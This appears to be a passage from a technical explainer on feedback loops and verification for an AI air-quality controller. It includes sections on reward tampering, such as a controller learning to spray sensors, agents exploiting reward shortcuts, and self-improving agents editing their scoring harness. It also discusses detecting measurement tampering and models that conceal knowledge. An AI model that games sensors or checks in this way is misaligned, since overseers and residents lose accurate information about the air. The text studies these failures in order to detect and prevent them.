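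Scientists measure the total ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU). 300 DU is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered by the atmosphere, and software estimated the ozone using 21 standard profiles. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, report in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that these profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. The software flagged totals below 180 DU as possible errors because nobody had reliably measured such low values.

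In mid-1984, the team processed the data for October 1983 and saw a sudden increase in flags. The team suspected a fault in the instrument and compared its readings with those of the ground station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 DU, which was wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths. The British station at Halley Bay had correct measurements, but they were not in the shared archive. The team had its confirmation only when the South Pole's readings for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's. It submitted a conference abstract in December 1984, and the British paper appeared in *Nature* in May 1985, three months before the conference.

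Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) reproduces a letter in which McPeters traces the myth to a NASA colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. McPeters and Bhartia had their own team's reputation to defend, but the abstract supports their dates. Joseph Farman, who led the British work, was more critical. A reader comment below Gavin's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) quotes an interview in which Farman says that the software flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. But he also says that NASA kept the readings and could go back to them.

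An earlier chance to compare the data came in October 1983, when one of Farman's colleagues wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 DU at Halley Bay. But the letter went to a NASA centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and the team that did had not yet processed that month's data.

The screening limits were based on past experience, so they flagged exactly the readings that showed something new. Those readings could be recovered because they had been kept. But the delay came largely from relying on a single reference station, whose readings were wrong. Readings from Halley Bay would have given the team a second check. For the city, a sudden rise in the share of flagged readings should trigger an investigation that uses more than one reference instrument.

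### Counting one estimate twice

A system can also mistake its own estimate for independent confirmation when it gets that estimate back from someone else. Suppose the city controller estimates PM2.5 at 38 µg/m³, with an error variance of 16, and sends this to a regional agency. The agency has no measurements of its own in the city, so it puts 38 in its regional map. The controller then reads the map and treats the figure as a second, independent estimate with the same variance:

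If a system combines two estimates that each have an error variance of 16 (µg/m³)² and assumes their errors are independent, it calculates a combined error variance of 1/(1/16 + 1/16) = 8, or a standard deviation of 2.8 µg/m³. If both estimates actually contain the same error, the variance is still 16, or a standard deviation of 4 µg/m³.

If the errors are normally distributed, the real probability that pollution exceeds the 35 µg/m³ limit is 77%. The controller would now calculate 86%, and after counting the returned figure four times it would calculate 95%, although nobody had made a new measurement.

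Something similar can happen in weather forecasting, where software may start from a forecast when estimating temperature from satellite measurements. If a weather centre then feeds that estimate into its analysis as an observation, part of the forecast is counted as evidence for itself. Hotta and colleagues list this reuse as one way a system's scores can appear to improve.

Covariance intersection is a cautious way to combine estimates when nobody knows how strongly their errors are related. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with error variances P₁ and P₂, it calculates

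1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

x = P × [ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂],

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to 1, a returned copy adds no information. In the city example, P is 16 for any choice of ω, which is correct. The combined variance P is never too small, whatever the correlation between the errors, as long as P₁ and P₂ are not too small themselves.

When covariance intersection combines two estimates of a single number, keeping the better estimate gives the lowest error variance, P. The method is more useful when each source is better at something different. For example, if the controller has an error variance of 4 in the north of the city and 36 in the south, and the regional map has the reverse, covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives a variance of 7.2 in both halves. Treating the sources as independent would give 3.6, which is too small if the regional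 map contains the controller's estimates.

If the sources are independent, this caution makes the stated variance twice as large as it should be, and the city may order measurements it doesn't need. A good provenance record can prevent this. If the agency lists the inputs to its map, the city can ask for a version without the controller's estimates, then combine that version with the estimates in the ordinary way, provided they share no other inputs.

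## How a system's decisions change the data it later sees

When the regional map returned the controller's own estimate to it, the controller became overconfident, but the air stayed the same. The controller's decisions can distort the data more seriously by determining where people measure the air, changing the pollution it was predicting, or affecting the sensors.

### Measuring where the record is longest

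Suppose the city buys a mobile monitor, and each day the controller sends it to the district with the most recorded exceedances. Districts A and B both exceed the limit on 20% of days, but A starts with two exceedances on record and B with one. The monitor therefore goes to A every day, and after 100 days the expected record is 22 exceedances for A and 1 for B. A model trained on these counts would treat A as 22 times worse than B, although the two districts exceed the limit equally often.

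Dividing by the number of visits would correct A's figure, but it can't correct the figure for a district that nobody visits. If B happened to have only one exceedance in its first ten visits, its recorded rate would be 10%, even if its real rate was 20%. A controller that always chose the district with the higher recorded rate might never return to B and discover the error.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of selective observation in software that tells police where to patrol. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day and can add new incidents only for that area. The probability of visiting each area is proportional to its number of recorded incidents. The model works like an urn that holds one ball per recorded incident, coloured by area. The officer draws a ball to choose the area, puts it back,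 and adds another of the same colour after finding an incident.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits is random and its distribution depends only on the starting record. If that record is 2 for area A and 1 for area B, area A has a 19% chance of ending up with more than 90% of the visits. If the rates differ at all, even if they are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets almost every visit.

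This can take a very long time. In the same model, if the records start about equal, the 11% area would need roughly 100 billion recorded incidents before its record was ten times as long as the other's. It happens faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, in which each recorded incident had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. The busier area should have received 57% of the visits, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

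Reports from residents reduce the problem, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. When reports and officers' discoveries are weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area 60% of visits, close to the correct 57%. But this assumes that residents report incidents at the true rate everywhere.

### Correcting for where the monitor went

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how likely the visit was. If the monitor goes to A with a probability of 90% and to B with a probability of 10%, the controller should drop 90% of the exceedances it finds in A and 10% of those it finds in B. A related method from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, keeps every record and divides by the probability of the visit:

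| District | Chance of a visit | Expected exceedances found in 100 days | Corrected count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 18 | 18 / 0.9 = 20 | 4 |
| B | 10% | 2 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 | 14 |

The corrected counts are right on average, but the one for B is very uncertain because it depends on so few visits. If B had no chance of being visited, no correction would be possible, so the city has to schedule some visits at random.

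In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the correction brought predictions close to the right ratio, though they remained noisy. PredPol uses mathematics developed for earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why this causes trouble: seismographs are everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it happens, but police find crime only where they go. Like the police, the city's mobile monitor collects data only where it goes, while the forty fixed sensors are more like the seismographs.

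More recent work suggests the effect varies with the software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore and found that they responded differently to feedback. Bias grew over time in most scenarios, except where a change in the crime data moved police attention to different neighbourhoods.

### Inspections, patrols and closed stations

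Environmental inspectors have the same problem, because they can record violations only at the sites they visit. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe EPA's choice of whom to investigate as a trade-off between exploiting what it already knows and exploring. They suggest that a formal algorithm might let the agency save money by doing less random sampling. But they also note that random exploration lets researchers measure an algorithm's effects, so an agency that cut it too far could no longer tell whether the algorithm worked.

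Residents' complaints about pollution play a role similar to that of crimes reported to the police. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) presents a system that combines these complaints with air measurements and weather data to help inspectors screen emissions from a steel producer's coke plants. Complaints can reveal a problem that no inspector was looking for. But if people near one plant complain more readily than people near another, inspectors who follow the complaints will find more violations at the first plant even if the two are equally dirty.

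Anti-poaching records can leave out much of a protected area. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) uses patrol records from protected areas in Uganda and Cambodia, many parts of which rangers had never patrolled. One of these areas had 72 rangers for a territory the size of Rhode Island. If a map square has no recorded snares, either there were none or nobody looked, and a model that treats both cases as "no poaching" will keep directing patrols elsewhere.

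Selective observation can also make pollution look worse than it is. The United Kingdom monitored black smoke, a form of particle pollution, for more than fifty years and greatly reduced the number of monitoring sites over time. Watson, Zidek and Shaddick (2018), in *A general theory for preferential sampling in environmental networks*, modelled the pollution at each site together with the chance that the site stayed open. They found that the authorities had moved monitors to the most polluted places and routinely removed them from the cleanest, which may have led to the population's average exposure being severely overestimated. If five stations read 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 µg/m³ and the city closes the two cleanest, the average rises from 30 to 40 even though the air hasn't changed.

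The authorities may have had a good reason for this, since a network meant to catch breaches of a limit needs few stations in clean areas. *Preferential monitoring site location in the Southern California Air Quality Basin* (2023) notes that agencies may close a site because it consistently complies. But this selection can bias results when someone uses the same data for another purpose, such as estimating health effects or training the city controller. *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (2014) applied a Horvitz–Thompson correction to black smoke data from 1970 to 1996. The authorities had not drawn sites with known probabilities, so the paper had to estimate how they chose them. The correction greatly reduced bias in simulations, but with real data it can be only as good as that estimate.

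### When a restriction hides the danger

Suppose the controller restricts traffic whenever it predicts at least a 50% chance that pollution will exceed the limit. It has learned from past winters that pollution exceeds the limit on 80% of cold, still days. It restricts traffic on 100 such days, and pollution exceeds the limit on only 30. The restrictions have prevented 50 exceedances, but in the record the controller's warnings appear to have been right only 30 times out of 100.

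If the city retrains the controller on data from that winter, the controller estimates that cold, still days have a 30% risk of exceeding the limit. This is below the threshold for restricting traffic, so it stops the restrictions, and the next winter 80% of those days exceed the limit. Retraining on that winter brings the restrictions back, and the cycle repeats. Training on all past winters wouldn't solve the problem, because the estimate would stay around 50% and the controller would restrict traffic in only about 60% of winters.

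The controller needs to predict what would happen without a restriction. Recording each restriction alongside the outcome is necessary, but if the controller always restricts traffic on cold, still days, the new data contain no unrestricted days with that weather for comparison.

Ordinary weather forecasts mostly avoid this problem because predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, notes that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in fields such as medicine. The controller is vulnerable because it acts on its own forecast.

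### Stable but harmful predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on that model, and ℓ for its prediction error. A model θ* is a stable point if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(data; θ) over data from D(θ*).

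A model is at a stable point when retraining it on the data that its own use produces gives the same model. The 50% rule has no stable point, because an estimate of 80% leads to data showing 30%, and an estimate of 30% leads to data showing 80%.

If the controller tightens traffic restrictions gradually as its predicted probability p rises, there is a prediction that stays accurate after the controller acts on it. Suppose the actual chance that pollution exceeds the limit is 0.8 − 0.5p. Starting at 80%, successive retraining gives 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, and the prediction settles at about 53%. Pollution then exceeds the limit on about 53% of days, as predicted.

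This forecaster is perfectly calibrated by the usual standard, but a full restriction would have reduced exceedances to 30%, so the city is accepting many polluted days that it could have prevented. Stability means only that the predictions fit the conditions that result from using them. Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model does not necessarily have the lowest prediction error when each available model is judged on the data it produces.

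Minimizing prediction error can be a bad goal because it can favor a policy that leads to more smog. If the city never restricts traffic and correctly forecasts an 80% chance of smog, the average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it always restricts traffic and correctly forecasts a 30% chance, the error rises to 0.21 because the outcome is harder to predict.

Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly the model affects the data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's overview *Performative Prediction* (2023), it converges to a unique stable point if

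ε < γ/β,

where ε is how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curve bends around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of that curve can change. For squared error in the city example, γ/β is 1. The gradual rule has an ε of 0.5 and meets the condition. The 50% rule fails it because a tiny change in the estimate can switch the restriction on or off.

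*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute, and it extends the definition of stability to mixtures of models. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that if part of the outcome (the "stable signal") does not depend on the model, suitably adjusted retraining converges to the direction of that signal, even when the model's own influence is much larger. For the city, the stable signal might be the tendency of still air to trap smoke. But retraining may still get the signal's size wrong, so a controller could rank days correctly by risk while putting too few of them above its threshold.

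### The medical version

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

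In an invented example, all patients used to receive treatment, and 60% of those with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survived six months. The policy then withholds treatment from patients with fast tumours, and their survival falls to 20%. This widens the gap between the groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A hospital that monitored only this ability, called discrimination, would think the model was working well.

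A change in discrimination is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people did before. For a bad outcome such as smog, and a system that acts on high-risk days, van Amsterdam and colleagues' results translate as follows:

| Policy before the controller | Discrimination rises | Discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict traffic | Controller made smog worse | Controller reduced smog |
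| Always restrict traffic | Controller reduced smog | Controller made smog worse |

These results assume only two kinds of day and an earlier policy that treated both alike, so the table shows why simple monitoring rules can mislead, but it can't serve as a diagnostic test. In the city example, discrimination should fall because restrictions bring the most dangerous days closer to ordinary ones. An alarm that triggered whenever accuracy dropped would prompt the city to withdraw a working controller.

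van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, its use has not changed the outcomes. If 80% of the controller's restriction days still exceed the limit, just as it predicted, the restrictions are doing nothing.

### Changing the reading instead of the air

So far, the sensors have correctly measured the air around them. Now suppose the city rebuilds the controller with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward rises when the average sensor reading falls, and decreases with the cost of each action. The city also gives the controller a fleet of street-washing vehicles to keep dust down.

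Restricting traffic lowers both the actual PM2.5 level and the sensor readings by 6 µg/m³, and deducts 5 points from the controller's reward. Parking a washing vehicle to spray beside every sensor lowers the readings by 10 µg/m³ and deducts only 1 point, but leaves the rest of the city as polluted as before. If each µg/m³ reduction in the readings adds one point, the net reward is 1 point for restricting traffic and 9 for spraying. The reward doesn't depend on the air away from the sensors, so the controller will learn to spray if it ever tries it.

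Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a system can tamper with its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, for instance by editing the program that converts readings into points, or with the function's inputs, so that the program works properly on false information. Their examples include a self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived, and a simulated robot that in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A system has an incentive to tamper whenever it can and doing so would increase its reward.

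If the controller also needs the sensors to plan its actions, falsifying them makes it less effective, which partly discourages tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that this restraint disappears when the reward comes from different observations than those used for planning. A city that rewarded the controller according to four stations but let it plan with the forty sensors would increase the incentive to tamper with the stations.

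An earlier theoretical paper considered what happens when a very capable system can rewrite everything it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box", a program between the system and the world that changes observations however the system likes. They compared four idealised agents:

- The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum.
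- The goal-seeking agent feeds itself observations that show the goal achieved.
- The prediction-seeking agent replaces the world with a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box, because it would learn nothing new from its own inventions.

The prediction-seeking agent is an extreme version of the forecaster that scores better when nobody prevents the smog. The knowledge-seeking agent would be little use to the city because its goal is information, not clean air. Both agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run exactly, so the paper identifies incentives but cannot show how often real systems will follow them.

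Small experiments show that trained systems can learn to tamper with their own reward signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave simulated agents an action that triggered this signal directly, and agents in all 80 training runs learned to use it. In comparisons with agents that lacked the action, the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to one or none. In one setting, agents would have earned the most reward by tampering once or twice and then finishing the task, so the strategy they learned was poor even by the standard of their own reward.

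*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reported a similar collapse, in which the number of solved runs fell from 20 out of 20 to four. But late in training, the agents pressed the shortcut on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from random behaviour. Measuring task completion revealed the problem, which a count of suspicious actions would have missed.

One proposed remedy is to base the reward on the system's beliefs about the world. If a controller accounted for having soaked a sensor, its beliefs would still show a polluted street, so the spraying would bring no reward. Everitt and colleagues warn that this works only if the designers can interpret those beliefs correctly and if some observations reveal the truth.

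### Asking the system what it knows

The city could instead ask the controller whether the air exceeds the limit. Researchers call the difficulty of getting a truthful answer "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. If the city trains the controller by comparing its answers with a reference station's readings, the controller might learn to report the actual air quality, or it might learn to predict the station's readings. Training rewards both equally as long as the station is right. Their answers differ only when the station is wrong, which is when the city most needs the truth.

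Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If its developers check its answers against another station, a capable reporter learns to disregard the gauge and infer the wind from its other measurements. But the paper proves that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system will reproduce them. It also proves that even perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee honesty if the evaluator could be wrong later and the training is based only on the system's behaviour. This second result shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

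Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested methods for detecting tampered measurements on language models. They built four datasets in which several measurements could all report success when the real outcome was failure. In one, a short program removes a diamond from a virtual vault and alters the checks so that they still report a diamond. The detectors could learn from examples known to be free of tampering, but had no correct labels for the rest. Some used signs inside the model associated with contradictory measurements. They beat simple methods on most of the datasets but did worse than a detector trained on the correct labels.

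Later research has kept looking for knowledge inside models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises evidence that a model's internal signals can show whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes test models from 2025 that researchers trained to use a secret while denying they knew it. These methods can recover only what a model has represented. If the controller has no information about the water on a sensor, its internal signals will be as wrong as its answer.

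When a system can rewrite its own code, checking that code is a more direct approach. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) planted pairs of edits, one harmful and one harmless, in the software that runs and scores AI agents. The best AI auditor classified 90.4% of the edits correctly. When the auditors had to find the harmful edits themselves, the two best found about 85% of them and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

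Wang and colleagues then audited published runs from five systems and found tampering in all five, affecting 18% to 85% of iterations. These rates are approximate because they used a cheaper auditor that sometimes flags tampering where there is none. In the two systems with the longest runs, some early edits remained in the final version. A controller that can edit its own data-cleaning software could similarly keep a bad filter through years of updates.

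### Which of these need intent

Selective observation and masked effects can arise from ordinary retraining alone. The mobile monitor example doesn't require AI, since an official with a spreadsheet would get the same result by always visiting the district with the longest record. A checker should therefore look for both problems in any system that learns from data its decisions affected, and ask for a log of every visit and restriction.

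Tampering requires an objective that depends on the reading, an action that can change the reading, and a learning or planning process that finds the connection. It does not require an intent to deceive. The simulated agents found their shortcuts by trial and error, and Wang and colleagues classify an edit as tampering by its effect on the system, whatever the reason for it. Intent would matter if a system planned its tampering to avoid detection, because it might then behave well whenever it recognised a check. For simpler cases, the checker can start by listing every controller action that might affect a sensor, including where the controller sends the washing vehicles.

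## Random checks and withheld sensors as protection against feedback

A list of actions that could affect a sensor shows where feedback might arise. To find out how much feedback has already distorted the controller's estimates, a checker needs measurements from places and days that the controller had no part in choosing. Random sampling is the simplest way to get them.

### Drawing a random sample

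Suppose the controller divides the city into 100 grid cells and labels each one daily as over or under the limit of 35 µg/m³. An independent checker has four filter samplers. Each evening a computer picks four cells at random, and a crew places a sampler at a random point in each for the next day. After 100 days the checker has 400 measurements from 10,000 cell-days, each of which had a 4% chance of selection.

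Random checks form a probability sample, in which every place and time has a known, non-zero chance of being checked. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025), in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, recommend such samples for judging any map made from satellite data. Random selection also breaks the feedback loop in which a monitor keeps returning to the district with the longest record of exceedances, because past exceedances do not affect the selection.

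Neither the controller nor the city's staff should know which cells were drawn until the day's labels are final. To prove afterwards that nobody chose the cells to suit a result, the checker publishes a single hash of the four cell numbers and a long random number before each day starts, then reveals the numbers later. Without the random number, anyone could find the cells by hashing all 3.9 million possible combinations. The laboratory that weighs the filters should not see the controller's labels.

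The precision of the result depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the city. For a share p and a 95% margin of d, the number of checks is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

With p = 15% and d = 3.5 percentage points, n is 400. A city with ten times as many cells would also need 400.

Leaving each sampler in place for a week costs less than moving it every day, but it yields less information, because a controller that is wrong about a cell one day is often wrong about it the next. If the correlation between its errors on any two days of the week is 0.5, the formula for the effective number of sensors gives 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent cell-days for seven days in one cell.

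Missing checks can cause larger errors than a small sample. Suppose 60 of the 400 checks should show an exceedance, but smoke clogs the filters in 18 of those 60. The measured share drops from 15% to 11% (42 of 382). Song, Kluger and colleagues simulated a similar problem with house prices in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) by making expensive homes up to ten times as likely to enter the checked sample. Every method they tried gave biased results. The checker should therefore report each failed visit and its cause, and not substitute an easier site.

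### Weighting by the chance of selection

The checker may want more checks where the controller's estimate is close to the limit. That is acceptable if each result then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

| Controller's estimate | Cell-days | Chance of a check | Checks | Checks over the limit | Cell-days each check represents | Estimated cell-days over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
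| Near 35 µg/m³ | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Elsewhere | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 21 | 50 | 1,050 |

The weighted total is 1,500 cell-days, or 15%. Without weights, the checker would report 111 out of 380, or 29%. Using the controller's own estimates to form the groups does not compromise the check. As Tyukavina and colleagues explain, the groups affect only the precision of the result.

### Checks confined to alerts

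Many verification schemes send people only to places where a system has raised an alert. Everywhere else the chance of a check is zero, so weighting cannot correct the result.

Forest monitoring shows how large the resulting error can be. In a worked example from a support site for forest-monitoring software, Open Foris' *include no change class in validation of land over change map*, a map covers a million hectares and marks 10,000 of them as changed. We can treat the change as forest loss:

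| Map label | Area (hectares) | Plots with real loss | Estimated loss (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| No loss | 990,000 | 10 out of 1,000 | 9,900 |

The real loss is about 18,900 hectares, almost twice the mapped area. Someone who visited only the areas mapped as loss would have concluded that the map was 90% correct and slightly overstated the loss. For this reason, Tyukavina and colleagues advise estimating areas from the reference sample rather than by counting map pixels.

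The figure of 9,900 hectares is based on ten plots, so its 95% interval runs from about 4,800 to 18,000. Missed loss tends to occur beside mapped loss, so the checker can narrow this range by treating a strip around each mapped patch, called a buffer, as a separate group and sampling it more densely. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,900 missed hectares are in a 40,000-hectare buffer. Splitting the 1,000 plots equally between the buffer and the rest of the forest would cut the standard error from about 3,100 to 2,000 hectares. The rest of the forest still needs plots, because otherwise the checker would have to assume that no loss was missed there.

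Random checks can also find no missed events even when there are many. According to Tyukavina and colleagues, if 50 random checks contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.5%. At that rate, the controller could have missed almost 400 exceedances among 8,800 cell-days it labelled as under the limit.

For alerts, the checker should measure delay as well as accuracy. If a clear image on 1 June shows intact forest and the next clear image, on 21 June, shows a clearing, the usual estimate of the clearing date is the midpoint, 11 June. An alert issued on 25 June would be 14 days late, give or take 10 days.

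### Prediction-powered inference

The 400 checks are accurate but few, while the controller's 10,000 labels are plentiful but possibly wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the checks to estimate the average error of the labels:

corrected estimate = average of all labels + average of (truth − label) in the checks.

A label is 1 if the controller puts the cell over the limit and 0 if not, and the truth has the same coding. The 95% margin is

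1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N),

where s is the standard deviation of truth minus label in the n checks, and v is the variance of the N labels.

In the city, the controller labels 12% of the 10,000 cell-days as over the limit. The 400 checks come out as follows:

| Controller's label | Check over the limit | Check under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over | 41 | 7 |
| Under | 19 | 333 |

The controller missed 19 exceedances and raised 7 false alarms, so the true value is higher than the label by an average of (19 − 7)/400 = 0.03. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 0.03 to 0.12 gives 0.15, or 15%.

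| Evidence | Share over the limit | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's labels alone | 12% | ±0.6 |
| Checks alone | 15% | ±3.5 |
| Labels corrected by the checks | 15% | ±2.5 |

The controller's figure of 12% is wrong despite its small margin of error, which reflects the large number of labels but not the errors in them. Combining the labels with the checks gives an estimate as precise as about 800 checks would give without the labels. If the checker had visited only the alerts, 41 out of 48 would have been right, and the "corrected" share would have been 10%, farther from the truth than the controller's 12%.

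The correction applies to the average over the whole period and does not show which of the other labels are wrong. The city could use it to report how often the air exceeds the limit, but not to decide whether to restrict traffic tomorrow.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on forest loss in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,596 plots with known outcomes. To show that any loss had occurred, they needed 21 checked plots with the method and 35 without it. The interval based only on a computer model's predictions was narrow and did not contain the true value.

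Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s. Forest researchers also use this family of methods. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a study of Peru in which adding a coarser map to a sample of sharper images cut the standard error of estimated tree loss from 9.1% to 5.1%.

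### Later versions and what they require

If the labels are poor enough, the original formula can do worse than the checks alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, presents a version that chooses how much weight to give the labels:

estimate = average of the checks + λ × (average of all labels − average label in the checked cell-days).

With λ = 0 this ignores the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. In the city example the best λ is about 0.8, which reduces the margin only from 2.5 to 2.4 points. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) uses decision trees to apply different corrections to different kinds of cases. With 800 checked samples of Amazon forest, its intervals were 9% narrower than those of PPI++.

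These gains are all modest, and a city can lose far more by training the controller on the checks. The controller would then fit the checked cell-days unusually well, so the correction would be too small. When Song and colleagues reused data this way, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time in the worst cases.

If the city has no other training data, it can use cross-prediction, which *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) introduces for this situation. For example, the city could divide the checks into five parts and train five models, each on a different four of the parts. It would then measure each model's errors only on the part left out of that model's training.

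These methods also depend on how the checker chose the sites. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, studied five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel, so the true accuracy of a crop map is known. They simulated six ways in which survey teams favour convenient parcels, and scored the maps from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed crops and false detections. Testing on the convenient parcels overstated the score by up to 0.20. Favouring large parcels or a single pilot area made a large difference, while staying near roads had surprisingly little effect in these regions.

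Zaytar and colleagues then estimated how likely each parcel was to enter the sample and weighted the checks accordingly, which cut the largest average error to 0.07. For a set of roadside images from Kenya, the same correction lowered the estimated score from 0.93 to 0.61, but a few heavily weighted parcels account for much of that change. Estimated selection probabilities are a fallback for when the true ones are unknown. Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that known probabilities give a correction that is right on average, whatever the spatial pattern of the errors. Without them, the result can still contain an error that the stated margin does not include.

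### Withheld sensors

Daily crew visits will eventually end, and they cannot show how conditions change from hour to hour. A withheld sensor can address both problems because it runs continuously. Its readings go to the checker but not the controller, and the checker compares them with the controller's estimates for the same place.

The number of sites matters more than the length of the record. Suppose the controller's lasting error varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 4 µg/m³, and its daily errors add independent variation of 6 µg/m³. The table shows how precisely the checker can estimate the citywide average error from randomly placed sensors.

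| Design | Standard error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| 4 sensors at fixed sites for 90 days | 2.0 |
| 4 sensors at fixed sites for 360 days | 2.0 |
| 8 sensors at fixed sites for 360 days | 1.4 |
| 4 sensors that move to new sites every 90 days, for 360 days | 1.0 |

Moving four sensors is therefore better than buying four more. The checker could also keep one or two sensors at fixed sites, because a change in the controller's error is easier to detect when the site stays the same.

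Withholding some of the existing forty sensors would make the controller worse. Morris, Carley and colleagues (2020) compared a standard US weather analysis with an experimental version that left out readings from many airports. The experimental version was generally worse for wind speed, temperature, visibility and cloud base height. They suggested withholding a smaller group that still represented coastal, mountainous, urban and rural areas. The city would do better to buy extra sensors for the checker.

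Withheld sites should also be spread out. NCEP's *Quality Control and the application of Cross Validation*, from the US centre that runs this analysis, describes choosing withheld sets in advance and discusses the Hilbert curve, a line that winds through every part of a map. Taking every tenth station along it gives a well-spread set. IRI's *cross validation*, a guide to climate software, describes selecting stations that are well spread and have few missing readings. But for air quality, the second condition could exclude the sites where sensors fail in heavy smoke.

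Information about a withheld site can reach the controller in several ways:

- A sensor that the controller uses may be only 50 metres away.
- The controller may have trained on the site's earlier readings before the checker withheld them.
- The satellite provider or a regional agency may use the withheld readings in a map that the controller reads.
- Engineers may keep adjusting the controller until it scores well at the withheld sites.

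The last of these can happen without anyone copying a reading. If engineers compare twenty equally good versions and each score has an independent random error of 0.3 µg/m³, the best score will be almost 0.6 µg/m³ too good. The checker can limit this by releasing scores only a few times a year and then moving the sensors. A site whose readings have been released should not return to the withheld group unless the city retrains the controller without those readings.

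Spatial separation keeps withheld sites away from the sensors in use. If the checker requires a distance of at least 500 metres, the score measures how well the controller estimates pollution only in places without a nearby sensor. Suppose the typical error is 2 µg/m³ in the fifth of the city close to a sensor and 6 µg/m³ elsewhere. Separated sites would give 6, sites next to existing sensors would give 2, and random sites would give the correct citywide figure, √(0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 6²) = 5.4. Separation also cannot make up for a poor choice of sites. When Zaytar and colleagues kept training and test parcels in different 5 km blocks, the score was still up to 0.18 too high because all the parcels came from the same convenient places.

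### Randomising the action

Random checks and withheld sensors show what the air was like, but not what it would have been like without a restriction. The most direct way to learn this is to choose at random on some days whether to impose one.

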